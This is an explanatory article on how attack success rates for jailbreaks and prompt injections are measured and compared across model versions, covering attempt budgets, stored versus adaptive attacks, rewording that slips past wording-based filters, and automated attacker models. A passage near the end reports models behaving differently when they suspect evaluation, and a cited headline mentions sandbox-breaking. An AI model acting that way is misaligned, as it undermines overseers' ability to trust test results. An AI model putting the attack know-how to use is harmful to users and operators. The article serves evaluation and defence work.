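# Attack success rates as a baseline for comparing language models over time

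## Attack success rates and the ways they are compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves against a language model under stated conditions. Developers publish these rates with new models, government institutes measure them for the models they test, and researchers use them to compare attacks and defences.

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 harmful requests that the model should refuse, such as a request for help setting up a phishing website. She applies a known attack to each request, sends the result to the model once, and checks the replies. If the model gives the attacker what he wanted in 20 cases, the attack success rate is 20 divided by 200, or 10%.

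### What goes into the number

The request sets the attacker's goal, and the attack is whatever the evaluator does to achieve that goal despite the model's safeguards. Safeguards are any measures that prevent harmful output or action, whether the developer trained them into the model or placed them around it. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that makes the model produce output that its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, the user is usually innocent, and harmful instructions in material that the model reads divert it from the user's task. For example, an email that an assistant has to summarise might contain hidden instructions to send out the company's recent correspondence. The goal in a prompt injection test is often an action, and the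 evaluator counts a success when the model carries it out.

The judge that decides which replies count as successes can be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a second language model with written instructions. Some replies are hard to judge. Lin and colleagues describe models that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content, and models that agree to help and then write nothing of substance. A program that looks only for "I'm sorry" gets both wrong. In the invented test, one judge accepted 20 of the 200 replies as successes, but another might have accepted 12 or 35.

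The usual formula divides by goals:

attack success rate = goals achieved ÷ goals tested

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The rate is the share of requests for which an attack succeeds. This equals the share of successful attempts when the evaluator makes one attempt per request, but the two can differ when she allows more. The number of attempts she allows per request is the attempt budget. If she makes ten attempts at each of the 200 requests, and 20 requests have one successful attempt each, the attack success rate is still 10%, while the share of successful attempts is 20 out of 2,000, or 1%.

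Some studies divide successes by attempts or by responses, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) does. Anthropic reports both attempt-level and scenario-level rates in the July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Opus 5. In its coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 prompt injection scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or roughly a third. The 0.56% is therefore not comparable with another laboratory's scenario-level rate.

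Allowing more attempts per goal raises the rate by goals even when the model is unchanged. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. They add that real attacks need not follow this formula, since some attackers learn from failure and some goals are harder than others.

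A ten-attempt success rate can't be calculated from a single-attempt rate alone, because the answer depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of 200 requests when each is tried once. If every request had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts apiece would break about 65% of them. If 20 requests always succeed and 180 never do, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

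Measurements on an actual system fall between the extremes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a prompt injection test on an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The average success rate across five harmful tasks was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success in every case, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some cases evidently resisted much better than others.

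An evaluator can also make success harder by requiring an attack to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) includes the required number of successes as a stated parameter in its version of the formula. Raising that number from one to ten can sharply cut the rate for the same attack, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count.

All these choices belong to the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, access, resources and criterion of success. In the invented test, the attacker sends one message and sees one reply. Anthropic describes the threat model for its own adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises against the very scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker typically does not know the target deployment and risks detection with every attempt. A given success rate is therefore less alarming under those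 conditions than if the attacker were a stranger sending a single message.

### Four comparisons with an earlier rate

Evaluators usually keep an attack success rate as a baseline, meaning a point of comparison for rates measured later. Suppose an evaluator measures a rate of 10% in March, then repeats her test in September and gets 6%. What she can learn from the drop of four percentage points depends on what she tested in September, and there are four common cases.

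**The same named model at a later date.** A company that approved a model in March wants to know whether it still has the same model. The name alone may not be enough to tell, because providers offer both snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a model, and aliases, which are names that the provider can point to a new snapshot. If the company uses a snapshot, the model has not changed, and the evaluator should look for the cause of the four-point difference in chance, the judge or the software around the model. If the company uses an alias, the evaluator may have tested two different models under one name. Lin and colleagues warn that changes to closed models used as judges make results harder to reproduce, and the warning applies equally to the model under attack.

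When a model is compared with its successor, the user wants to know whether upgrading will leave the product more or less exposed, and the developer wants to know whether its safety work has worked. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of successful attack attempts fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, and from 17.44% to 0.41% with it off. Both improvements are large, but the first is roughly twelvefold and the second more than fortyfold, so a customer who is upgrading needs the figure for the setting they use.

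A buyer comparing models from different providers wants to know which would be harder to attack in the buyer's own use. Anthropic reports that, on a set of 1,130 stored prompt injections, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from one of the competing providers, and the test conditions were not identical. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. It also warns against a direct comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that model was among the targets in the competition that produced the attacks. Governments also compare models across providers. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek more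 vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones.

A model's attack success rate in one deployment may not carry over to another. A deployment is a model together with its settings, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), filters and tools. For example, a firm that has a rate for a model as a coding assistant may get a different rate when the same model browses the web. Without added safeguards and with extended reasoning on, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test. The change in deployment does not explain the whole gap, because the browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers (people whose job is to attack systems to find their weaknesses) and allowed ten attempts per scenario, while the coding test allowed 200. Comparing results within the browser test isolates the effect of deployment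 better. When Anthropic kept the same model but switched on its strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

### The other meaning of "baseline"

Much of the research literature uses "baseline" differently, to mean the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response when no attack is applied. Maple and colleagues use the word this way, as do Nguyen and colleagues. A clearer name for this is the unattacked rate.

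An earlier attack success rate is a baseline for comparing results over time or between systems. The unattacked rate, which an evaluator measures on the same model at the same time, is a baseline for measuring how much the attack adds to simply asking. Suppose the model in the invented test gave unsafe replies to 8 of the 200 requests in their plain form, or 4%, and last year's model had an attack success rate of 15%. The new rate of 10% is then six points above the unattacked rate and five points below last year's rate. A reader who does not know which baseline is meant could think the model is either worse or better.

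Any attack success rate should be reported with the success rate for plain requests, because some models often comply without an attack. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a language-model judge counted 24% of plain requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, as successes. That was more than half the 44% rate for one attack that allowed a single response per goal.

The success rate without an attack also depends on how many times each request is sent. When Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B in their main benchmark, the same judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, it counted a success on half of them. Some replies in that experiment were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% may overstate the attacker's success, but a zero from a short test is weak evidence that a model always refuses.

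### From a description to a claim about safety

An attack success rate of 10% describes how one attack performed on 200 requests, as scored by one judge on one day, and later results can't make it false. The claim that a model is safer than its predecessor is an inference, because it also covers future requests that weren't in the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why a higher attack success rate does not by itself show that a jailbreak method is better. A research team tries two methods on one system and gets rates of 65% and 40%. Similarly, if 65% of patients on a new drug survived three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors would ask whether the difference could be chance, and then whether three-year survival is the right measure given side effects and cost, before concluding that the new drug was better. Fewer successful attacks likewise show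 that a model is safer only if the requests resemble what attackers want, the judge detects harm when it occurs, and the attacks resemble what attackers would do.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, because attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. A fixed attack set is a collection of attack prompts that the evaluator runs unchanged on every model. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the model or safeguard under test behaves. The two can produce very different success rates. In its experiment, CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which resisted previously tested attacks significantly better than the version before it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the upgraded model on a random portion of the test's user tasks and tried them on tasks they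 had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

The upgrade did better than its predecessor against the old attacks, but it was still highly vulnerable to someone who studied it. The jump from 11% to 81% is the difference between two attacks on the same model, so it does not show that the upgrade was less secure than its predecessor.

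Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, the attacker had optimised its attacks on Claude Opus 5's predecessors and then reused them on the new models. An evaluator comparing two versions this way should check which of them the attacker had practised on.

There are three views on how to compare attack success rates across versions of a model. The first is that evaluators should repeat the same attacks on every version, so that any change in the rate is not due to different attacks. The second is that they should attack each version as hard as possible, because real attackers will. The third is that they should use a benchmark whose maintainers update the attacks and link new results to old ones. Under any of these views, the value of a comparison depends on whether the two rates measure the same quantity, whether the judge made the same errors both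 times, whether the difference exceeds sampling error, whether the model tested is the system in use, and whether one version's rate predicts the next version's.

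## The case for repeating the same attacks on every version

The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to run the same attack prompts on both, with the same judge and settings. Evaluators can then attribute any change in the attack success rate to the model, apart from chance variation. Software engineers similarly rerun a stored set of tests after every change to a program. They call it a regression when something that used to work stops working, and the term also applies when an attack that failed on one version of a model succeeds on the next.

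Repeating the same attacks also shows which prompts changed. Suppose the evaluator from the invented test runs her 200 attack prompts again in September, and the successes fall from 20 to 12. If nine of the 12 also succeeded in March, then 11 prompts have stopped working and three have started to. She would need to run those three again to rule out luck, but a fresh set of attacks could have given the same 6% without revealing that any prompts had started working. Matching results prompt by prompt also allows paired statistical tests, which can detect smaller differences.

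The method also takes little work, because the hardest part, finding the attacks, happens only once. Testing each later version requires only running the prompts and judging the replies, and another laboratory with the same files can repeat the work.

Old attacks also remain a threat, because people keep sharing them and anyone can copy and paste them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

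### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues used part of their collection to compare three snapshots of GPT-3.5, dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They grouped the prompts by similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, 30 in each of 13 areas such as fraud and malware, and asked each combination five times, making 107,250 attempts in a full run. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, and a general description of the topic counted as a failure. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

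| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain questions, no attack | 55 prompts from the largest groups | Most effective of the 55 | 129 prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

Little changed between March and June. In November the average success rate for the main set fell by about 85%, and 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 10%. Since the prompts and questions were the same, the drop must have come from the model or from a filter OpenAI had placed around it.

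### Recognising the wording or resisting the goal

The success rate without a jailbreak prompt stayed at about 41% while the others fell. It was that high because the questions covered areas such as political lobbying and legal advice, where GPT-3.5 usually answered. By November, a jailbreak prompt worked much less often than simply asking. If OpenAI had made the model more reluctant to help with the forbidden goals, the plain questions should have produced fewer answers too.

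Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, inside the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. The November snapshot refused to answer these too, so the jailbreak text around the questions must have triggered the refusals. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

The attack success rate can fall because a model refuses requests with familiar wording, even if it is no better at resisting the attack's goal. Such a model may refuse a familiar request to build a phishing website but still help when the same request is worded differently. A fixed attack set contains only the familiar wording, so the rate alone can't show whether the model would refuse the request however it was phrased.

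Rewording the prompts can test whether a safeguard catches only their exact wording. When Shen and colleagues had software reword the 55 prompts, the November snapshot's average attack success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The rate for the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. It typically took several rewordings to exceed a prompt's original rate, so part of the rise may come from the extra attempts. The average stayed well below June's 67%, either because the safeguard caught more than the exact wording or because the rewording weakened some of the attacks.

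Recognising known wording is still useful because it stops people who copy prompts from the web. But the protection is incomplete, and three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time against the November snapshot. It can also inconvenience innocent users, since Shen and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary role-play requests.

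An evaluator who repeats a fixed set of attacks can add two controls with little extra work, by putting a harmless question inside each attack prompt and by asking each harmful question in its plain form. If the new version refuses the harmless questions more often than the old one did, but refuses the plain harmful questions no more often, a lower attack success rate is more likely due to the model recognizing the attack wording.

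### Updates that did not bring more protection

A new version of a model may resist old attacks less well than the last. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which they later extended to newer models, Liu, Cong and colleagues compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and found that updates did not consistently improve robustness.

Their jailbreak test used three automated attack programs on a set of forbidden questions, and GPT-4 judged the results. These attacks are adaptive, so the test repeated the same methods but not necessarily the same prompts. Another of their tests came closer to repeating identical attacks, because it gave each version of a model stored inputs that had been altered to make it misclassify a text, for example by labelling a positive review as negative.

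GPT-3.5 shows why it is worth repeating the same attacks on every version. The November 2023 snapshot, which had refused to add 1 and 1, resisted the jailbreaks best overall. The next snapshot, from January 2024, was weaker, so a customer who upgraded would have been wrong to assume that the earlier protection carried over.

The results for GPT-4 depended on the attack. The January 2024 version refused most often against all three attack programs, but against one of them, its April successor refused least often of the four versions tested. An average over the three could have hidden that regression. GPT-4o mostly improved from version to version, while upgrades to Llama and Qwen often brought no gain.

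Liu and colleagues also found that the November GPT-3.5 snapshot did poorly on ordinary tasks. In one test with no attack applied, it labelled the sentiment of sentences correctly only 18.9% of the time, against 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. It often ignored the required answer format. They suggest that new safety systems at OpenAI may have harmed performance on other tasks, though they could not check this because the model is closed. An evaluator who looked only at the jailbreak results would have picked this snapshot as the best of the three.

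Repeating a test can also reveal that a provider has changed the model behind an alias. Liu and colleagues ran the misclassification test weekly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late January 2024. The GPT-3.5 scores shifted between 12 and 19 February, and OpenAI's release notes show that it switched the alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one on 16 February. GPT-4's scores barely moved. Liu and colleagues had no time to run the jailbreaks weekly, so their results show that repeated testing can detect a switch, but not how much the switch changed the attack success rate from one week to the next.

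### Models too weak to follow the attack

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it isn't capable enough to do what the attack requires. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *JailMeter* when they re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. They applied each method to 60 harmful questions they had written, which gave 660 attacks. Their judge keeps only the parts of a reply that bear on the original question, then counts a success only if those parts answer it completely. The version of the judge used in this experiment agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases.

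Newer models generally had lower attack success rates, most clearly within the same family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved. That may be right, but developers of newer models have also had longer to study published attacks, so part of the drop could be because the models recognize those attacks. The harmless-question control would help separate the two explanations.

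Some smaller models had lower attack success rates than larger ones. Huang and colleagues explain that many of the attacks give long, multi-step instructions, which smaller models often fail to follow. The smaller models' replies are incoherent or miss the point, so the attacker gets nothing useful. Larger models can follow the instructions, so they are more exposed once an attack gets past their safety training.

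Comparing a model with a more capable successor is harder because the attack success rate on a fixed attack set may rise when the developer makes the model better at following instructions, even if the safety training stays the same. Customers are more exposed in that case, but a developer who looks for a new fault in the safety training won't find one.

The same problem may affect some of the Llama results. Liu and colleagues report that the first Llama models rejected nearly all the plain forbidden questions. Meta had released those models without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse, so many of the "rejections" were probably failures to produce a usable answer. Liu and colleagues also found that larger Llama models tended to be easier to jailbreak than smaller ones, which fits Huang and colleagues' explanation.

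In the *JailMeter* experiment, several methods did far worse than their inventors had reported, because they rewrite the harmful request into a different one. The model answers the new request, but the answer doesn't serve the original goal. Anyone building a fixed set of attacks should check for this before storing one. Otherwise a strict judge will record a failure for every version of the model, and a lenient one will count harmless answers as successes.

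### The series that developers publish

Developers now publish their own repeated tests. Anthropic reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Its 1,130 stored attacks, mentioned earlier, cover 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

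The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. With a single attempt, it fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. For two other recent Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the chance within 15 attempts was 2.6% and 5.9%.

Each attempt here uses an attack from a fixed stock, so 15 attempts are an easier test for the model than 15 by an attacker who adapts. The number of attempts also affects how far apart two models appear. Single attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, roughly fifteen times the rate for Opus 5, but over 15 attempts Sol's rate was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5. Sol's rate over 15 attempts would have been 38% if the attempts were independent, so its weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

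The set is also useful for tracking other developers' models. GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of 20.8% for 15 attempts, close to that of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other GPT-5.6 variants had higher rates, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to the newer Luna would have doubled their exposure to these attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next model in the series, says that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of agents without the usual added safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The success rate for one family of attacks can therefore hold steady or fall while the model gets worse in other ways.

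If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its attack success rate could fall with no gain in safety for users. This is a concern for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. There is no evidence that such suspicion lowered the success rate of prompt injection attacks. It is also unlikely to explain the earlier fall from 5.5% to 2.0%, because Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.8.

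Gray Swan has begun publishing its own comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the chance of compromise across 15 prompt injection attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Claude models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it funds these assessments itself and controls the conclusions. This is better than a developer testing its own rivals, although Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with a testing tool and developed some of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. The 2.3% for Gemini is comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5 only if the attacks and test conditions match.

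Changing the attacks makes success rates hard to compare across versions, even when the same company supplies both sets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. That figure and the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 come from different attacks, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent ninefold improvement is due to the model. Anthropic has also retired another Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored so close to perfect that the results no longer distinguished between them.

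### What a repeated test can support

Repeating the same attacks on every version is a good way to find regressions on known attacks. If the attack success rate rises by more than chance would explain, the new version is more vulnerable to those attacks, whether because its safety training is weaker or because it has become better at following instructions. A rise is more informative because developers have strong reasons to lower this rate.

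A fall in the success rate is weaker evidence, mainly because developers can train against a known set of attacks. They can add the prompts to the training data with a refusal as the correct response, or train a filter to detect them. The rate on that set then drops, perhaps to zero, while a reworded attack may work nearly as well as before. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a responsible developer will want to block jailbreak prompts that are circulating on the web. The November GPT-3.5 snapshot shows what the result can look like. Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

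Keeping the attacks secret helps somewhat. Anthropic says its models never see the environments from its browser test during training, and readers need that assurance for any fixed set of attacks. But outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so the method becomes much less reproducible. The secrecy is also incomplete when an outside evaluator tests a closed model, because she has to send her prompts to the provider's servers. One compromise is to publish part of the set and hold back comparable attacks for occasional use. If a new version resists the published attacks better but not the others, its developer has probably trained against the test.

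## The case for attacking each version as hard as possible

Real attackers can go beyond last year's prompts, so on the second view, evaluators should judge each version by what the best attacker of the day can do to it. This is the usual standard in computer security, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper follows a principle from 1883 that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the system works.

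### Why old attacks give only a lower bound

Consider one harmful goal and all the attacks that a capable attacker could use today. The attacker can achieve the goal if at least one of those attacks works. An evaluator with a stored set tries only some of them, so she may miss one that works, but she never counts a goal that no attack achieved. Leaving aside chance and judging errors:

success rate with the stored attacks ≤ success rate with all available attacks

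The measured rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. An average over several stored attacks is also a lower bound, because it can't exceed the success rate of the best attack.

In the invented test, the stored attack succeeded on 12 of the 200 requests in September, or 6%. Suppose a colleague spends a week studying the September version and develops an attack that succeeds on 120 requests, including 8 of the 12. Together the two attacks succeed on 124 requests, or 62%. The 6% was correct for the stored attack, but the model was already just as vulnerable before the colleague started work.

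The two rates can differ this much because each attack exploits a particular weakness, and a model can have many. A developer who trains a model to refuse one kind of prompt may leave its other weaknesses unfixed.

The bound also loosens over time. People find new attacks, which raises the rate the best attacker could achieve, and developers train against published attacks, which lowers the rate on the stored set. The success rate of old attacks can therefore keep falling even if models get no better at resisting new ones.

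The choice of stored attacks creates a further problem, because evaluators usually keep the ones that worked on earlier models. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all possible attack prompts, but their failures are unrelated. Prompts collected because they broke the first model would succeed every time on that model and about a tenth of the time on the second, although the second is no safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test that uses prompts attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI notes that this is expected.

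### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests typically used stored prompts, or general-purpose attack programs that had small computing budgets and were not tailored to the defence.

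The new tests largely followed each original procedure but used a stronger attacker. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, gave it ample computing power and let it revise its attacks based on the results. They checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled the scoring system.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
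|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Separate filters that detect attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The results for trained defences matter most when comparing versions, because developers also train new models on known attacks. Stored attacks from a benchmark for agents succeeded against one of these defences 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Nasr and colleagues point out that research on image classifiers had already run into this problem, with training on a fixed collection of attacks giving little protection. Training helped when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it trained, but only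 against the kinds of attack included in the training.

The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively broke every scenario, while the stored attacks broke none. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Even a good automated attack may therefore give only a lower bound on the success rate attackers can achieve, although the combined effort of several hundred people is a high standard to compare it with.

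These results show that a success rate near zero on stored attacks is poor evidence of security for all four kinds of defence. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't show how much computing power an attack would need, because the researchers deliberately left it unrestricted. The researchers accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

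CAISI's January 2025 exercise showed the same pattern in a commercial model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models at resisting the known attacks in AgentDojo, a public test framework for agents, but new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Government teams developed the new attacks in a simulated office workspace, but the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments.

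That last result helps answer the common complaint that adaptive tests give the attacker knowledge of the target that an outsider wouldn't have. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment, because they can practise on a different one.

### Saturated tests and a trained attacker

A test is saturated when it no longer separates recent models, as happened with the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic retired. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows this happening in two tests of known prompt injections, where a score of 1.000 is perfect. The first covers connectors, which link a model to outside services, and the second uses stronger attacks on search and other tools.

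| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The connectors test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5, since neither has any room to improve on it. By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them.

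In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a replacement for such tests, a model trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting while completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs (post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text).

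By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, which had a perfect score on the connectors test. The score was accurate for the attacks in the test, but an attacker that could adapt still found others that worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, failing on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. (OpenAI's "direct" injections come from the user, who tries to override the operator's instructions, so they are closer to jailbreaks as defined here.) An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

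Using the same attacker on old and new models makes these results easier to compare than results from different rounds of testing. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and earlier models only on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker precursors. The drop shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would perform against an attacker that wasn't used in its training.

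Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave less impressive results. In Anthropic's stored-injection test, which hid instructions in outside material, single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 0.05% figure, which came from a different kind of attack, but customers shouldn't take 0.05% as the model's general failure rate. OpenAI also tested the model with jailbreaks that adapted over several turns of conversation, and found it about as robust as GPT-5.5. It calls those results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

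GPT-Red's direct attacks stopped being a useful test within two months. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of them and called that test saturated too. GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which do use outside material, succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. Once developers train against a strong attacker, it goes out of date just as a stored set of attacks does, unless it keeps learning too.

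OpenAI partly solves this problem by testing with attackers it has kept out of training. For Astra, one such attacker wrote half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests also used attackers that were kept out of training and differed considerably from those used in it. Astra improved on earlier models in the multi-turn tests, which is better evidence of general robustness than the 99.99% figure.

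In a replica of an existing prompt injection challenge, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better than their automated search. The two comparisons used different people, targets and rules, so they don't show a trend, but they do mean that an evaluator can't assume one type of attacker will remain the strongest.

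### Measuring effort instead

If the best attackers eventually break every version, their success rate stays near 100% and can't show progress, even though the work required may increase. The UK AI Security Institute measures that work as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests to one model.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two attacks performed similarly, so comparing success rates would have missed most of the difference between the systems.

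The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These attacks reliably extract forbidden information that is nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Making jailbreaks take longer to find still helps the defender, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

It is harder to say what caused the increase, because the institute doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as "between model generations", which could lead readers to assume that the second system succeeded the first.

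The 10 minutes also leaves out the work of whoever discovered the public weakness. Part of the fortyfold difference may therefore be due to a ready-made attack being available for the first system when testing began. Testers could break the second system just as quickly if someone published the new attack and the developer did nothing about it.

Both figures concern biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most other areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the jailbreak time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. That thirtyfold gap is nearly as large as the change over six months, so times can be compared across versions only if the type of request stays the same. The talk also reports that jailbreaks took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for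 others.

The institute has not published a second trends report to extend the comparison. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reports that in later tests of GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round before launch, some within hours. These attacks involved a different type of misuse, so they can't be used as the next data point after the 7 hours.

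Expert time is also becoming a less complete measure of effort as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. An evaluator who reports only human hours could record a fall in effort when the attacker has instead bought more computing power.

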